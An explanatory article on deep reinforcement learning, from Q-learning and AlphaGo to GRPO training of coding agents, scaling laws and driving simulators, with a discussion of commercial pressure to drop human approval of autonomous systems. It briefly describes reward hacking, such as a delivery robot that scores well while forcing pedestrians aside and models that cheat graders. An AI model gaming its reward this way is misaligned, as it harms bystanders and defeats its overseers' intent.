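# Deep reinforcement learning and the commercial pressure to deploy autonomous decision systems

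## What is deep reinforcement learning, and why does it produce autonomous systems?

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to make decisions without showing them the right ones. The network tries actions, gets back a number that measures how well things went, and changes so that actions like the successful ones become more likely. The method combines the older fields of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, and deep learning, which fits neural networks with many layers to large amounts of data. Researchers made the combination famous with video games and the board game Go. Engineers have since tried it on robots, data-centre cooling, electronic trading and, in the last few years, language models.

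Reinforcement learning produces a rule for acting, whereas most machine learning produces a prediction that a person then uses. This is why people who study the social effects of AI took an early interest in it. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) predicted that as such systems improved, economic pressure would push people to hand them more decisions. That prediction depends on how the method works and what it needs to work.

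### Observation, action and reward

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent and an environment. The agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions that affect what happens next. The environment is the real or simulated setting in which the agent acts during training. After each action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores how well it did. This loop then repeats. At most steps the reward may be zero.

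A robot that delivers parcels on a university campus, for example, observes camera images, its position and its battery level. It can drive, turn or stop. It earns 10 points when it delivers a parcel and nothing otherwise. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, including things the cameras don't show, such as a locked gate around the corner. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network.

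An agent that grabbed the nearest reward at every step would often do badly, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay. This is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that, written out term by term, reads

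$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots \;\middle|\; s_t = s \,\right]$$

where *s* is the current state, π the policy, *r* with the index *t* the reward for the move the agent is about to make, *r* with the index *t+1* the reward for the move after it, and so on. 𝔼 stands for the average over everything that chance might do.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot stands at a fork. The street takes five moves, and the 10 points arrive with the fifth, so four discounts apply and the route is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. A shortcut through a courtyard takes three moves and is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, but there is a gate after the second move that is sometimes locked. If it is locked, the robot has to go back and take the street, which makes nine moves in total, worth 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30. If the gate is locked half the time, the courtyard is worth 6.20 on average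 and the street is the better choice. If the gate is open 70% of the time, the courtyard is worth 6.96 and is the better choice. The robot's preference follows from the reward, the discount factor and how often the gate is locked, without a programmer specifying which route to take.

A real robot has to learn those habits by going there. Q-learning, a common family of algorithms, estimates the return from taking a particular action in a particular state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the best next action, and shifts the old estimate towards that sum. The estimate for the move that ends in a delivery soon gets close to 10. The estimate for the move before it drifts towards 9, and the one before that towards 8.1, so over many trips the credit for a delivery spreads back to the fork. The agent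 must also act at random now and then, or it would never detect that somebody had started leaving the gate open.

### What neural networks added

Early systems stored the policy as a table with one entry for each state. A table works when there are only a few states, such as a fork and a gate, but it fails for camera images because almost no image occurs twice. A neural network replaces the table with a function that can handle new inputs. It also learns features from raw pixels, whereas earlier methods relied on human experts to design them.

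Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used one network design, with the same settings, on seven Atari 2600 games. The network's input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and its reward was the change in score. The agent's behaviour determines its training data, so if it comes to favour moving left, it trains mostly on the left side of the screen. To counter this, the researchers stored the last million frames of experience and trained the network on random samples from them. The agent began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in ten over the first million frames. After training, the system beat all previous learning methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. By 2015 the approach covered 49 games with no game-specific features (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For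 Economics*, 2026).

Go was harder because the number of possible games is enormous and it is difficult to tell who is ahead. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained one network to pick moves and another to evaluate positions. The networks learned from human experts' games and from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

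A later system, AlphaZero, learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules, started it from random play and scored each finished game −1, 0 or +1 (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In chess, it overtook Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. The four hours understate the computing involved, since 5,000 specialised chips were producing practice games and another 64 were training the networks. AlphaZero also used the network to guide a search through possible continuations before each move, so its playing strength did not come from the network alone.

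### Why learning from results yields a system that acts

In supervised learning, people supply the answers. To build a program that reads CT scans, engineers collect scans along with experts' diagnoses and train a network to reproduce the diagnoses. The network's diagnosis of one scan has no effect on the next, and a doctor can act on it or ignore it.

A reward carries much less information than a correct answer. If a network learning to drive gets ten points on arrival, the score doesn't show which of several hundred turns of the wheel helped. In the Atari games, Mnih and colleagues noted, thousands of steps can separate an action from its reward. The network has to find out which actions help by trying them and seeing what follows, so it acts during training, often millions of times, with nobody approving each move. (A network can also learn from a stored record of earlier behaviour, but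 then a person or another system did the acting.) Training produces a complete rule for behaviour, which also gives an action in situations that never came up in training. Against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo met positions it had never seen and still played at least as well as a human expert would have.

The central idea in *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) is that the designer states the goal as a reward and leaves the agent to work out the behaviour. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) argues that this matters for regulators, because the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in the outputs, which an inspector can check, while those of reinforcement learning enter when somebody defines the task. The campus robot's reward, for example, counts parcels but includes nothing about pedestrians, so a policy that makes people jump aside scores as well as a considerate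 one. Earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking.

None of this forces anyone to connect a policy to motors or a bank account. A hospital could run a policy that picks drug doses and show each choice to a doctor as a suggestion. Conversely, a network that has learned only from labelled examples starts to act as soon as an engineer wires its output to a steering wheel. There are also mixed cases, such as companies that strategically deploy ordinary machine learning, which Gilbert and colleagues regard as doing a kind of "human-driven RL" with engineers taking part in the loop. Still, reinforcement learning strongly tends to lead to autonomy, because it produces a policy that already acts without approval, and somebody has to build and pay for any approval step.

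### Four traits of agency

The word "agent" is used loosely. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) make it more precise by treating agency as a matter of degree. They name four traits that increase it, particularly in combination. *Underspecification* is how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it. *Directness of impact* is how much its actions affect the world without a person in between. *Goal-directedness* is how much it behaves as if built or trained for a particular measurable objective. *Long-term planning* is how much its decisions depend on one another over time in the service of a goal, or how far ahead its predictions reach.

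Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system takes a topic and returns the finished review, so the user no longer decides which papers to include.

Training by reward more or less automatically increases three of these traits. The reward sets a measurable objective without specifying the method, and the return links decisions many steps apart. The fourth trait, directness of impact, depends mainly on how people deploy the system. Chan and colleagues consider it the trait closest to autonomy. Still, a factory robot may be autonomous enough to run unattended for weeks and have almost no agency, because its actions affect only the product in front of it. Chan and colleagues also caution that reinforcement learning is not the only way to build agents, and that calling a system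 an agent does not make the people behind it any less responsible.

### Approval, supervision and full autonomy

Autonomy here means the degree to which a system's decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple job. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A coarser division into three levels is enough to follow most disputes about deployment. The campus robot's decision when it reaches a busy road illustrates the difference between them.

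Under human approval, the robot stops at the kerb, sends its camera picture to an operator and crosses only once the operator accepts. Under human supervision, it crosses when its policy selects that action, while the operator watches and can stop it. Under full autonomy, it crosses and the operator reads about it later in a log, if at all. The robot, the road and the network are identical in all three cases. If the operator is distracted or busy with other robots, a robot that needs approval waits at the kerb, while a supervised robot can cross with nobody ready to stop it.

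The usual terms blur this distinction. The ethics guidelines on the European Commission's website refer to human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. A comparison of scales in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) uses "in the loop" to mean that a human approves the action, "on the loop" that a human does not veto it, and "off the loop" that the system acts and then informs the human. Whittlestone and colleagues, however, use "in-the-loop" for a person who can oversee the system and intervene in every decision, which is closer to supervision. A company that promises a human in the loop could therefore mean that a person approves each action or only that a person can intervene.

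Oversight after the fact also cannot undo some actions, however it is arranged. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates who must approve an action, which a designer decides, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action. A wrong turn on campus wastes a few minutes, but a collision cannot be reversed.

### The 2021 argument

When Whittlestone and colleagues wrote, most AI in use supported identifiable decisions, such as those of doctors, stockbrokers and lawyers, and keeping a person in charge of them was fairly straightforward. They expected deep reinforcement learning to take over whole processes. In one of their examples, a system that adjusts a building's energy use might make so many small changes that nobody could practically review them, even afterwards. If it kept learning once installed, its behaviour might also change faster than people could follow.

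As systems grow more autonomous and can be put to more valuable uses, there will "inevitably be economic pressures to trust systems to make more decisions" and not wait for slow human input. The paper does not spell out a mechanism, but one is easy to supply. Suppose the robot takes a tenth of a second to decide when to cross and the operator takes thirty seconds to answer. While the robot is clumsy, waiting for the operator makes it considerably safer. As the robot improves, waiting adds less and less safety but delays the work just as much. Better technology therefore raises the value of removing the person, even if the person has not become slower or more expensive.

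As a result, oversight weakens, though it need not disappear. People can review decisions later, monitor the system and step in, or set limits in advance, such as an automatic shut-off that alerts someone when a reading passes a threshold. Whittlestone and colleagues doubt that such limits are always enough, and raise the option of not deploying the system until something better exists.

A high-stakes domain is a field in which a wrong decision can cause death, injury or large financial or public harm. The paper's examples are energy, transport and agriculture. No single person or group fully understands such systems, which is a reason both to want a machine that can handle the complexity and to fear its mistakes. An agent that learns purely by trial and error has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it. In 2021, engineers lacked adequate ways to verify that a policy was safe, even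 if it no longer changed after training. The paper predicted that companies' long-term financial return would drive most commercial deployment, so the people who choose the reward may not be the ones harmed by a bad one.

The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for its economic part. It relies heavily on the word "inevitably", and the paper neither measures the pressure nor gives any dates. The paper also predicts pressure without saying how often companies will give in to it. A company that has to pay for every collision has its own reason to keep the operator.

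Nor did the paper claim that the moment had arrived. Deep reinforcement learning worked best, it said, under four conditions:

- a well-defined environment, in which designers can specify the observations, the actions and the time steps
- a clear reward that suits the task, carries enough information to learn from and is hard to game
- plentiful data, which in practice means fast and easy interaction with the environment
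- ample computing power

Go meets all four conditions, given enough chips. The campus robot struggles with most of them. Rain and crowds are hard to specify, nobody knows how to write down a reward for considerate driving, and each practice trip takes minutes and may end in a collision. Whittlestone and colleagues thought that all four conditions rarely hold in reality, and gave this as the reason deep reinforcement learning had not yet been widely deployed. They could list only a few uses: Facebook notifications, cooling in Google's data centres, parts of J.P. Morgan's electronic trading, and some robotics and manufacturing. Two years later, Chan and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning systems able to make decisions over long periods in open-ended settings had still not seen widespread public deployment.

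According to the 2021 paper, wider deployment would be worrying if work on rewards, robustness and security lagged behind. The paper also warns that better simulators might leave the public with fewer warning signs, since a company could train an agent privately and release it finished.

Autonomous systems could spread because the technology improved, without undue commercial pressure, so their spread alone would not prove the 2021 paper right. A company that removes the operator once its robot crosses roads more safely without one has made a sensible decision. The question is whether commercial pressure leads companies to give up human approval sooner, or in more dangerous fields, than the proven reliability of their systems would justify. Evidence of this would include companies that dropped approval before they had the safety data, or just after a rival did. The case would be weaker if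 companies kept approval for years after their systems could manage without it, or if the law or the cost of accidents set the pace. The paper could also be right about the economics but wrong about the technology, if the most autonomous products turn out to owe little to reinforcement learning.

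## How does reinforcement learning turn a language model into an agent?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in enormous collections of human writing, which is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning terms, the result is already a policy, since it maps an observation (the text so far) to an action (the next token). But it has been trained to continue text plausibly, so it may follow a bug report with another bug report instead of a fix.

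Reinforcement learning trains the same network further, based on the results it produces. Companies first used it widely to make chatbots' answers more agreeable. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served as the reward. The newer approach uses verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass tests or doing a calculation that has to match a known answer. Such tasks come close to meeting the four conditions that Whittlestone and colleagues set out in 2021. The environment is software, so designers can specify it. The reward is clear, though not always hard to game, and practice requires little except computing time.

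Pretraining is still necessary. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go ends with a winner. A network that produced random tokens would almost never write a working program and earn a reward to learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason nobody yet trains language models from experience alone.

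### One training step

Coding agents practise on tasks such as fixing an online shop's software that calculates the wrong delivery date for any order placed on 29 February. The model receives the faulty function and a description of the problem, and has to write a corrected version. The grader, the program or model that scores an attempt, runs a set of tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

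The model attempts the task several times, say eight. Each token is a random draw from the model's probabilities, so the attempts differ. Two pass and six fail. The training program then gives each attempt an *advantage*, a number for how much better it did than the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts, std is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

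Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in 2024. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes it as the predominant way to train on verifiable tasks. Older methods usually trained a second network to estimate the value of the situation and compared each reward with that estimate. GRPO instead compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. It is crude in that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too, and it takes many further attempts to separate the useful tokens from the useless ones.

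Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. If only one attempt in eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the division can also magnify trivial differences. Composer 2 is the coding agent Cursor trained for its code editor. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but the designers deduct a little for length, so that four score 1.00 and four score 0.98. The standard deviation is only 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The small difference in length now pushes the model about as hard as the difference between right and wrong did before. Cursor therefore left the division out.

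The last part of the step limits how far the model moves. For each token, the training program computes

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon^{-},\,1+\epsilon^{+})\,\hat{A}\right)$$

and adjusts the network to make the average of this quantity as large as possible. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the version that made the attempt. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 and a token in a passing attempt had a probability of 10%. Raising it to 12% increases the quantity, but raising it further adds nothing, so the push stops there. For a token in a failing attempt, the push stops at 8%. Eight attempts are a small sample, and one of the two passes may have been luck. The clipping keeps a single batch from changing the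 model drastically, and the next batch starts from the new probabilities.

### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail, because every score and the mean are 0. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the task even though the attempts used computing time.

Task difficulty therefore has to match the model's current ability. If the model solves a task 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain both successes and failures (1 − 0.98⁸). With 64 attempts per group, the figure rises to 73%. Barber and Denain interviewed and corresponded with 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and several of them wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches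 about 70%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently dropped problems at 90% and found that this improved the performance the model could eventually reach.

The total number of attempts in a training run is the number of problems per batch, times the attempts per problem, times the number of updates. On a fixed budget, more attempts per problem therefore mean fewer problems or fewer updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). They found that the best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off. On their easier problems, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when they tried up to 2,048.

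*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning are the ones the model never solves, so they provide no training signal. Trainers can mix in easier tasks in the hope that the model will become able to solve the hard ones. They can also keep making new tasks as the model improves. Cursor did this for Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, because the model had begun to get most of its training problems right.

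### From one answer to hundreds of tool calls

So far the model has written one answer and stopped. An agent has to act, observe the effect and act again. Engineers build this loop with ordinary software, often called a harness, that checks the model's output for requests in a fixed format, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

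Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out what this changes formally. In single-answer training there is one state (the prompt), one action (the whole response) and one reward. In agent training the state changes after each action, the agent observes only part of it, and its actions include tool calls as well as text. The two objectives are

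$$J_{\text{answer}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(a)\,\right] \qquad J_{\text{agent}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where *a* is the response, *T* is the number of steps and *R* is the reward for taking an action in a state. The second expression is the return from the previous section, so a language model that uses tools faces the same kind of problem as the campus robot. Some questions need the extra steps. To find the nationality of the director of a certain film, an agent must first look up who directed it, because it cannot write the second search query until it has read the result of the first.

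The agent's environment consists of the actions available to it and everything that determines their effects, such as files, installed programs and the state of a website. A task is an instruction to achieve something in that environment, and it comes with a grader.

- **A code repository.** The environment is a copy of a software project at a moment when some of its tests fail, with an operating system and tools for reading and editing files. The task is to fix the bug. The grader runs the tests.
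- **A spreadsheet.** The environment is an imitation of Excel. One task is to turn a table of raw sales data into a pivot table showing revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a reference solution.

An imitation spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often contains only one. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor produces coding tasks in bulk. An agent receives a working project with many tests and removes one feature without breaking the rest. The task is then to restore that feature, and the existing tests grade the result. Demand for environments has created an industry of specialist suppliers, and buyers' first concern is whether a model can cheat the grader.

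The group-based update works for these long attempts with little change. For Composer 2, Cursor had the model make several attempts at each coding problem, ran its tool calls in an isolated container and scored the final state of the code. When an attempt grew longer than the model could take in at once, the model wrote a summary and continued from that. The final reward applied to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training also favoured summaries that kept the information needed later.

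An attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it even harder to trace a reward back to particular actions. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and goes on to finish the job, the mistake hardly affects its score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a second kind of training to address such mistakes. It inserted a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trained the model towards those probabilities without the hint. This is closer to supervised learning, since the hint supplies something like a correct answer.

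*OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained an agent first on examples of good behaviour and then with reinforcement learning, and compared 100 attempts from each stage. After reinforcement learning, general-purpose operating system commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of the agent's tool calls as it used more specialised tools. It also checked its work more and recovered more often from failed commands, though recovery remained its weakest skill. An agent working unsupervised needs these habits because an unnoticed failure early in a long job can spoil the rest.

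As with the game-playing agents, the training software executes actions, here tool calls, without anyone approving each one. Cursor trains Composer in the same harness that its customers use, so that training resembles real work. Reinforcement learning changes only the network, while engineers write the tools, the loop and any requests for the user's permission.

### What more computing power buys

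Reasoning models brought this kind of training to wide attention. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024 and trained on maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its method. An experimental version, R1-Zero, used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computing power used for its pretraining. Reinforcement learning was then a small addition to pretraining, and nobody could reliably predict what ten times as much would achieve.

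Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on that problem. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained it on maths problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and measured the model's average pass rate on these every 100 updates. After comparing design choices in shorter runs, they combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 chips working for just over four days. A curve fitted to the first half of that run predicted the second half closely. The curve is

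$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1+\left(C_{\text{mid}}/C\right)^{B}}$$

with these parameters:

- *C* is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning so far.
- *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *R* with the index *C* is the pass rate after spending *C*.
- *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that training would approach with unlimited computing power.
- *C*mid is the amount at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
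- *B* is an exponent that sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

The possible gain is *A* − *R*₀, and the fraction is the share of it achieved so far. If *B* is 1, using three times the midpoint amount gives 1/(1 + 1/3), or 75% of the gain, and nine times gives 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%. Reaching 99% takes 99 times the midpoint amount. A larger exponent lowers the multiples needed to reach these percentages. In one comparison of recipes, ScaleRL's exponent was about 2, so three times the midpoint amount would give about 90% of the gain.

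Some choices raised the ceiling, such as using more precise numbers in the network's final layer, which lifted it from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, including how to normalise the advantages, mainly affected how fast the model approached it. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning, and allowing longer reasoning slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems, and a company that reaches it can change any of them. The predictions were for maths problems from the same collection as the training problems, with a smaller test that added code. Khatri and colleagues left the study of agents that work over many steps to future research.

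Their curve takes the pretrained model as given. In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published a law that covers both stages, based on chess. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally, with reinforcement learning, to solve chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. Chess made it affordable to try 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The law they fitted is

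$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

*L* is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games it has not seen. *N* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of tokens in pretraining. The function *f* gives the success rate after a reference amount of reinforcement learning, *C*ref, and *g* gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in that amount. If *g* were 0.05, ten times the reinforcement learning would add five percentage points. This straight line approximates the S-shaped curve only before it flattens.

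Better pretrained models performed better after a given amount of reinforcement learning and gained more from each further increase. Using the fitted law, Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rises as budgets grow, from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. These estimates apply only to small models playing a game with a perfect grader. Better pretraining also led to higher and faster gains when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on maths, but they did not work out the best shares there. Cursor similarly found that models that predicted code better earned higher rewards after the same reinforcement learning.

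### How much of the training is reinforcement learning?

The clearest public figures from companies come from Cursor. For Composer 1.5, it scaled reinforcement learning up twentyfold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, used more computing power than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, a launch graphic attributed about 85% of all computing power to Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning together, according to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*.

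These shares are far above the 3.75% for R1-Zero, but the comparison is loose because post-training includes more than reinforcement learning, and the 85% also covers further training on code. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had pretrained and released, so Cursor could focus on the later stages, whereas a laboratory that pretrains its own models must also put effort into pretraining. The unit of measurement also matters, because the same number of calculations can take longer in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, as Shen and colleagues note.

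Evidence about the largest laboratories is less direct. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of improvement. If so, reinforcement learning mattered a great deal to the models that businesses were then starting to use as agents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift away from pretraining and questions the efficiency of the new method. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that it takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match what a model gains from 100 times more computing power when answering. Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis but considers the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin, and points out that the cost of reaching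 a given level of capability falls fast. The published scaling curves do little to settle this because they cover much smaller models than the ones in dispute.

### New abilities or more reliable use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. The usual test compares pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, with pass@*k*, the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@*k* unchanged for a large *k*, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both had enough attempts, and many concluded that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model can already do.

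In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated which changes in a model's output account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, so training had narrowed the range of solutions the model tried.

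This supports sharpening in a broad sense, because the base model could write nearly all of a good solution itself. But another of the researchers' tests counts against the simplest version. They used a sampling method that makes the base model favour its own most probable solutions, and it brought no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. The few decisions that mattered had to come from the trained model, and training may have taught it just those decisions.

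In chess, researchers can track the probability a model gives each move throughout training. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved in the larger models. Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference in maths, where more attempts per problem improved reliability on easy problems and increased the range of hard problems solved.

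The evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities is stronger for agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for information and gave it 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching. On 100 questions where one search depended on the result of another, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. A version that imitated expert solutions to the same training problems solved 73. On maths problems without tools, the base model and the reinforcement-trained model each solved 84 out of 100. Cursor likewise reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during training.

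A net gain of four questions from one small model is weak evidence, and the base model might have solved a question on the hundredth attempt after failing it 64 times. Zhai and colleagues also attribute the improvement mainly to better use of search results, which involves choosing more often among strategies the base model already had. Both sides may well be right about different tasks. When a task takes many dependent steps, a model that handles each step more reliably can complete sequences that the base model would practically never complete by chance.

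Sharpening alone makes a model better suited to autonomous work. A person who asks a model for ten solutions can pick out the one that works, so an unreliable model may still be useful. An agent working without that person acts on its first attempt unless a program can check it. Small differences in reliability also compound over a long job. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time, and one error ruins the result, it finishes correctly in about 8% of cases. At 99% per step, it finishes correctly in about 61%, even if it has learned no new steps.

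## What has deep reinforcement learning achieved in driving, robots and machine control?

An untrained policy has to fail many times before it succeeds. When a coding agent fails a practice task, the training software quickly restores the files and starts again, but a physical robot can't be reset this way, and its parts wear out. Engineers therefore do most reinforcement learning for physical machines in simulation. They have taken this approach furthest in driving, where simulated cars now learn to handle dense traffic without any human examples.

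### Practising without a car

Real roads also rarely produce the dangerous situations that a driving system can learn most from. In the United States, people drive about 800,000 km for each crash reported to the police, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), although the figure can be as low as 24,800 km in a difficult city such as San Francisco. A simulator can produce near-misses on demand. PlusAI, which develops software for self-driving lorries, says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it can make 60% of the simulated drivers change lanes at the same moment.

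Driving simulators differ greatly in speed. CARLA, a widely used one, draws realistic streets but runs at only tens of frames per second. Others leave out the images and represent a street as a list of objects with positions, speeds and sizes. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.3 million steps per second on a single GPU with this approach, where a step is one decision by one simulated road user. Reinforcement learning needs billions of steps, so most driving research uses lists of objects.

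A policy trained in simulation may come to depend on details of the simulator that the real machine lacks. Making such a policy work in the physical world is called sim-to-real transfer, and the usual method is to vary the simulated conditions so widely that the policy cannot rely on any one version of them. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) gave each simulated vehicle a different grip on the road, multiplied its steering and acceleration commands by factors between 0.9 and 1.1, and hid all these values from the policy. Policies trained without the hidden factors steered too much or too little when the researchers moved them to CARLA, a second simulator that also differs from a real car, and made no meaningful progress there.

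Another approach is to train a neural network to act as the simulator. Such a network, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict how a scene will develop and what the sensors would register. In February 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, introduced a generative world model and said its software had driven billions of miles in virtual worlds (CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026)). Engineers can use a text prompt to change the weather or time of day in a recorded street scene, and the model generates matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser light).

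For reinforcement learning, the simulated traffic has to respond to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replaying a recording as "like stepping into a video replay". The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, which misleads a policy that learns from the effects of its actions. For example, if the car brakes sharply, a recorded van may drive straight through it from behind.

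### Self-play in Gigaflow

In a driving simulation, something has to control the other cars. Programmers can write rules for them, but traffic that follows rules is predictable. In self-play, the policy being trained drives every vehicle, so the traffic improves as the policy does.

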